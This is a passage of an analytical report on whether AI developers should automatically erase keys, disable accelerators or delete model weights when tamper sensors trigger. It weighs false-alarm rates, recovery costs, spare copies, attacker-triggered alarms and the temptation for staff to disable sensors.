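| A fault cuts off German medical connectors | A technician's visit | None reported |

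In the cases that ended well, someone was able to regain access. RAND's ban on key recovery at SL5 would rule this out, so a developer that followed the ban and also used automatic erasure would need to keep several independent copies of the key in HSMs, arranged so that no single fault could erase them all.

### Whether any AI developer destroys weights

AI developers' public safety frameworks and system cards do not appear to include any policy of destroying model weights in response to an alarm. In the policies that METR compared in 2024, developers instead promise stronger protection against theft as models become more dangerous.

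The nearest thing to an exception was a rule in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025. If a model needed the stricter ASL-3 protections and the company couldn't put them in place immediately, it would first try a temporary measure with the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If that failed too, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights".

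This was quite different from a tamper response because the trigger was the company's own failure to meet its security standard, and its executives would have had time to consider alternatives. Anthropic also considered deletion a last resort and expected to need it rarely, if ever. If only the safeguards on a public product were inadequate, the company would withdraw the model and could bring it back later. Withdrawal wouldn't be enough for a security failure, because it doesn't stop anyone from stealing the weights.

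In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, to avoid closing off options irreversibly. For nearly four months, another of its policies could have required it to delete one of those models. It could probably have satisfied both by keeping the weights offline in an isolated facility, which is close to the temporary measure that Anthropic preferred under the other policy.

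Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026) has no rule about deleting weights. In it, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research, and promises ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

Anthropic may not have changed its mind about deletion specifically. In the rewrite, it dropped several commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did, on the grounds that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. Deleting a frontier model would be an extreme example of stopping alone.

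Developers might have undisclosed destructive measures, and they have good reason not to tell attackers what would trigger them. They probably already use zeroization in a limited way, since cloud key services commonly store master keys in HSMs that erase themselves when someone opens them. Those services keep copies of the keys in other HSMs, so one device can erase itself without destroying anybody's model.

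## What a false alarm would cost

What a false alarm costs an AI developer depends on what it destroys and what is left afterwards. There are four main possibilities:

- **A session key**, the working copy of the decryption key that a server holds while it runs. The key service can send another.
- **One accelerator**, if the response permanently disables hardware. The owner has to buy a replacement.
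- **One site's copy of the weights.** The owner can restore it from elsewhere, but the site can't run the model in the meantime.
- **The last copy anywhere**, or the last key that decrypts it. The developer has to train the model again.

Some simple arithmetic shows roughly where automatic destruction stops being worthwhile.

### Why almost every alarm would be false

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 100,000 accelerators with tamper sensors, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering by mistake in a given year:

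100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a year

Suppose also that a real intruder tampers with one of the machines once a decade, and that the sensors detect this 90 percent of the time. That makes 0.09 real alarms a year, so the share of alarms that are real is

0.09 ÷ (100 + 0.09) ≈ 0.09 percent, or about one in 1,100

Each sensor makes a mistake only about once in a thousand years, but there are so many sensors and so few intrusions that false alarms far outnumber real ones. Screening healthy people for a rare disease has the same problem.

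Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for tamper sensors on AI accelerators, but failure rates for ordinary data-centre parts give some idea of what is achievable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that connects accelerators, cites an estimate that a training job on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably hit its first failure within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a similar figure of one failure about every 30 minutes, based on current GPU failure rates.

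Some equipment fails less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and switches at Alibaba failed each month, or about 0.7 percent a year. The sensors in the example would still have to fail only about one-seventh as often as those links.

Repairs could also set off the sensors. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If that rate applied to servers with eight accelerators each, the developer's 12,500 servers would have 3,000 to 7,500 failures a year. Even if the sensors never malfunctioned on their own, staying within 100 false alarms would mean that repairs could cause a false alarm after at most one in every 30 to 75 failures. Such a low rate seems optimistic when people open machines several times a day.

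The false alarm rate would probably fall with experience. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, largely by tracking down recurring faults. Tamper sensors might improve similarly, but a developer that connected them to an irreversible fail-safe on the first day would be unable to undo the effects of early false alarms.

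### When destruction is worth it

Destroying something in response to an alarm makes economic sense if

probability of theft × loss from theft × share of the loss prevented > cost of destroying

Suppose a theft would cost $10 billion and destruction would prevent half of that. It wouldn't prevent all of it, because the erasure might come too late or the thief might find another copy. If recovering from the destruction costs $1 million, destruction pays when the probability of theft is above

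$1 million ÷ ($10 billion × 0.5) = 0.02 percent

If the developer has to retrain the model for $1 billion, the threshold is 20 percent.

In the example, an alarm means that the probability of theft is at most 0.09 percent. This is more than enough to justify a $1 million recovery, but less than a two-hundredth of what would justify retraining. The most that destruction could cost and still be worthwhile is about $4.5 million per alarm. That limit depends heavily on how often the sensors make mistakes:

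| False triggers per device per year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Highest cost worth paying per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 | $450,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 1,100 | $4.5 million |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 110 | $45 million |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 in 12 | $410 million |

Destroying a model that costs $1 billion to retrain would be justified only if the whole fleet produced no more than about one false alarm every three years. Even sensors a hundred times as reliable as those in the example wouldn't meet that limit.

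The assumed rate of intrusions is the least reliable number here. RAND's count of one or two leaked models covers the whole industry up to 2024, but it would miss any theft that went undetected. If intrusions happened once a year instead of once a decade, the limit would be ten times as high, about $45 million, which is still less than the cost of retraining.

The $10 billion loss is also a guess, though not an absurd one. RAND cites an estimate that NotPetya, malware that wiped computers around the world in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in total damage. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

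The rule also overstates the benefit of destruction, because it compares destroying something with doing nothing. Developers can usually halt the machines and investigate instead. If a reversible halt would prevent 40 percent of the loss and destruction would prevent 50 percent, destruction should get credit only for the extra 10 percent. The threshold then rises to 0.1 percent for a $1 million recovery, slightly above the probability of theft that an alarm in the example can justify. For $1 billion of retraining, it rises to 100 percent, so even if the theft were certain, destroying the model would at best break even.

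### What each loss might cost

Rental prices give a rough value for an accelerator's time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used $1.90 to $2.20 an hour for an H100 when it estimated what the model Grok 4 cost to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a wider range of $1.50 to $3.00 for a similar chip. At $2 an hour, the losses look something like this:

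| What the false alarm destroys | Rough cost | Probability of theft that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A session key on a server answering questions | $16 for an hour's downtime | Practically zero |
| A session key during a very large training job | Up to $300,000 | 0.006% |
| One accelerator with four years of use left | $70,000 | 0.0014% |
| The weights at a site with 100,000 accelerators | $4.8 million a day | 0.1% for each day |
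| The last copy of a model | $490 million to $1 billion, plus the delay | 10 to 20% |

Losing a session key costs more in training than in answering questions because one failed part can halt the whole job, which then restarts from its last saved state. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* mentions saving to remote storage every three hours. On that schedule, an interruption would waste an average of an hour and a half of work, or $300,000 across 100,000 accelerators. The real figure should be much lower, because a cluster that size would break down about every half hour and have to save far more often. At that rate it would have about 17,500 failures a year, so another 100 would make little difference.

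Erasing an accelerator's keys provides most of the benefit of disabling it and costs less. To justify losing a $70,000 chip as well, disabling it would have to prevent an additional 0.8 percent of the loss from theft. Unless the designers doubted that the erasure was complete, the developer would lose about 100 working chips a year without any benefit. The $70,000 estimate is based on rent and is probably too high for an H100, because rent also covers electricity and old chips lose value, but newer chips cost more.

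If one enclosure held a whole rack, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, disabling its 72 accelerators would cost about $5 million, slightly over the limit in the example. But the developer would need only about 1,400 enclosures. If each had the same 0.1 percent chance of a false trigger, there would be 1.4 false alarms a year. About one alarm in 16 would then be real, which could justify a much larger loss. However, a rack needs more sensors than a chip, so its false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

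False alarms may also come in clusters. A cooling failure could overheat a thousand accelerators in the same hall and trigger their temperature sensors together. The developer would lose $70 million if the sensors disabled the chips, but only an afternoon's work if they erased session keys.

It is less clear whether wiping a site's copy of the weights would stay within the $4.5 million limit. At $200,000 an hour for 100,000 idle accelerators, that limit allows about 22 hours of downtime. Restoring a one-terabyte model takes only 2.2 hours over a 1-gigabit connection, but it could take a day or more if someone has to carry the model there on encrypted disks. A larger site would have less time. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the upfront cost spread over five years, that is about $23 million a day, so the limit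 allows less than five hours.

This result shows the rule's limits. If each of 100 false alarms a year shut a site for 22 hours, the site would be down for about three months of the year. The expected savings might balance the cost, but no company would accept that much downtime. A developer would need much better evidence than a single sensor reading before wiping a whole site.

### Retraining from nothing

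The $1 billion assumed for retraining is a little high for past models, but about right for the next ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts Epoch's figures up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) forecast that the largest models would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. All these estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish their costs.

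The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing for research. Denain and Wu put it at about 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024, or $500 million out of $5 billion. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. A developer that lost only its weights would still have its code, its data and the lessons from those experiments, so it wouldn't have to spend the whole $5 billion again. If the accident also destroyed the training data and research records, the cost could get much closer to $5 billion. At that cost, destruction would break even only if the theft were certain.

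These costs don't include lost time. Retraining the model can take months, during which the developer couldn't sell it or use it for research, while competitors would continue developing theirs. For a leading company, the delay could easily cost more than the computing.

The best argument for extreme measures is that $10 billion is far too low for a model that could help kill millions of people. A larger loss does lower the threshold, but at one real alarm in 1,100, the theft would have to cause about $2.2 trillion in damage before destroying a $1 billion model became worthwhile. Damage that large would also call into question whether the developer should keep the model at all, since tamper sensors miss some intrusions and do nothing about many other kinds of theft.

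### The price of spare copies

The obvious protection against losing the last copy is to keep several, but a thief needs only one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a year and a 0.5 percent chance of being stolen. With three independent copies,

chance of losing all three = 0.01³ = one in a million

chance that a thief gets at least one = 1 − 0.995³ ≈ 1.5 percent

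The extra copies almost eliminate the risk of losing the model but nearly triple the risk of theft. If retraining costs $1 billion and a theft costs $10 billion, they make the developer worse off:

| Arrangement | Chance of total loss | Chance of theft | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 0.5% | $60 million |
| Two copies | 0.01% | 1.0% | $100 million |
| Three copies | 0.0001% | 1.5% | $149 million |
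| Encrypted copies, with the key in three shares, any two of which rebuild it | 0.03% | 0.0075% | $1 million |

With these numbers, a second full copy is worth keeping only if losing the model would cost more than about $5 billion. This supports RAND's preference for few copies. At SL3, RAND would keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations and require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy.

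Automatic destruction gives the developer a reason to keep more copies of the weights. If false alarms raised the chance of losing each copy from 1 percent to 10 percent, keeping two copies would be cheaper overall than keeping one. A device meant to prevent theft would then have doubled the number of places the developer has to guard. Engineers can easily miss this indirect effect when they judge a tamper response only by how well it protects the machine it is attached to.

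Splitting the key among three custodians works much better than adding full copies, because the developer can then store the encrypted weights in several places. The table assumes each share has the same chances of loss and theft as a full copy.

The $1 million figure is too low because it assumes that the shares fail independently. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same trick would give a thief two shares would add $10 million to the expected cost. Similarly, a 1 in 10,000 chance that one faulty update would wipe three full copies would make total loss about a hundred times as likely as the table shows.

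RAND's SL5 ban on key recovery might still allow this arrangement. The ban covers alternative ways to recover a key, but combining two custodians' shares could be the only way to get the key at all.

### Alarms that an attacker sets off

The arithmetic so far covers only accidental false alarms. A rival could also trigger them on purpose to slow a developer down, without needing to defeat the enclosure or steal anything. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes a related warning from NIST that attacks on a machine's start-up firmware can permanently disable the machine.

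What an attacker gains from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Triggering 1,000 sensors that erase session keys would cause an outage until the key service sent new keys. If the sensors disabled accelerators instead, the attack would destroy about $70 million of equipment, and replacements might take months to arrive. A system that could erase the last copy of the weights would be the most attractive target, because an attacker could do $1 billion of damage without carrying anything out of the building.

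An attacker could also use false alarms to prepare for a theft. If they caused an extra 100 a year, the share of alarms caused by real break-ins would fall to about one in 2,200, and staff might start to ignore the sensors or make them less sensitive. The attacker could then open a machine with less risk of a response.

At 100 false alarms a year, the fleet would average one every three or four days, and ten unrelated ones would almost never fall on the same day. Ten in a day therefore suggest a common cause, such as a cooling failure or an attack. A sensible system might let a few devices trigger their destructive fail-safes automatically, then switch to a reversible halt and call in staff if the number keeps rising.

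An attacker who knows about such a cap could use it up by triggering destruction on unimportant machines before opening the one that matters. This is a serious weakness if destruction is the only defence, but much less so if every device can still erase its session key after the cap is reached. Erasing a session key does so little harm that the developer has no reason to limit it.

### Alarms that staff switch off

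People who work with the sensors would learn how often the alarms are false, and even diligent, loyal staff might respond less carefully as a result. In the example, they would deal with about two alarms a week and might wait eleven years for a real one. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Staff are under the most pressure to disable sensors when an alarm destroys something valuable. A technician who might wreck a $70,000 chip by opening a server has a good reason to turn off its sensors first, and a manager whose training job keeps stopping has a good reason to approve it. If the sensors are off on 10 percent of the machines, the average chance of detecting an intruder falls only from 90 percent to 81 percent. But an intruder who knows which machines are unprotected will choose one of those, and the chance of detection is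 then close to zero.

Developers already disagree about how much disruption to accept for the sake of security. Among the measures RAND proposed for SL4 and SL5, its experts argued most about those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND also notes that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and studying how models work, would break its SL3 rules because they give researchers full access to the weights. Researchers will look for ways to keep using the tools they rely on.

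RAND describes a commercial version of the same pressure in internet security. Suppliers often keep supporting old protocols with known flaws because cutting off outdated devices soon brings complaints or lost revenue, while leaving the flaws in place usually doesn't. A developer would face a similar choice about whether to leave a troublesome sensor switched on.

Companies can sometimes accept a large disruption. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But senior managers chose that delay once and could plan around it. It is harder to stay as disciplined when interruptions are unexpected, happen twice a week and are nearly always false alarms.

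To address this, RAND relies mostly on authority and enforcement. At SL3, the software must have no way to bypass two-person approval. At SL4, the security team has what RAND calls "unreasonable" power to refuse requests from developers and managers. At SL5, staff may not break a security rule even to fix a system that is down, for example by plugging an outside device into the isolated network. These rules are probably necessary, but they depend on managers still supporting them during an expensive outage.

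Removing the reason to bypass the sensors would help more. If opening a server only erases its session key, the technician can leave the sensors on, make the repair and have the server request a new key after it passes attestation. The secure procedure is then also the easiest. If triggering a sensor permanently disables the chip, someone has to turn the sensor off before every repair.
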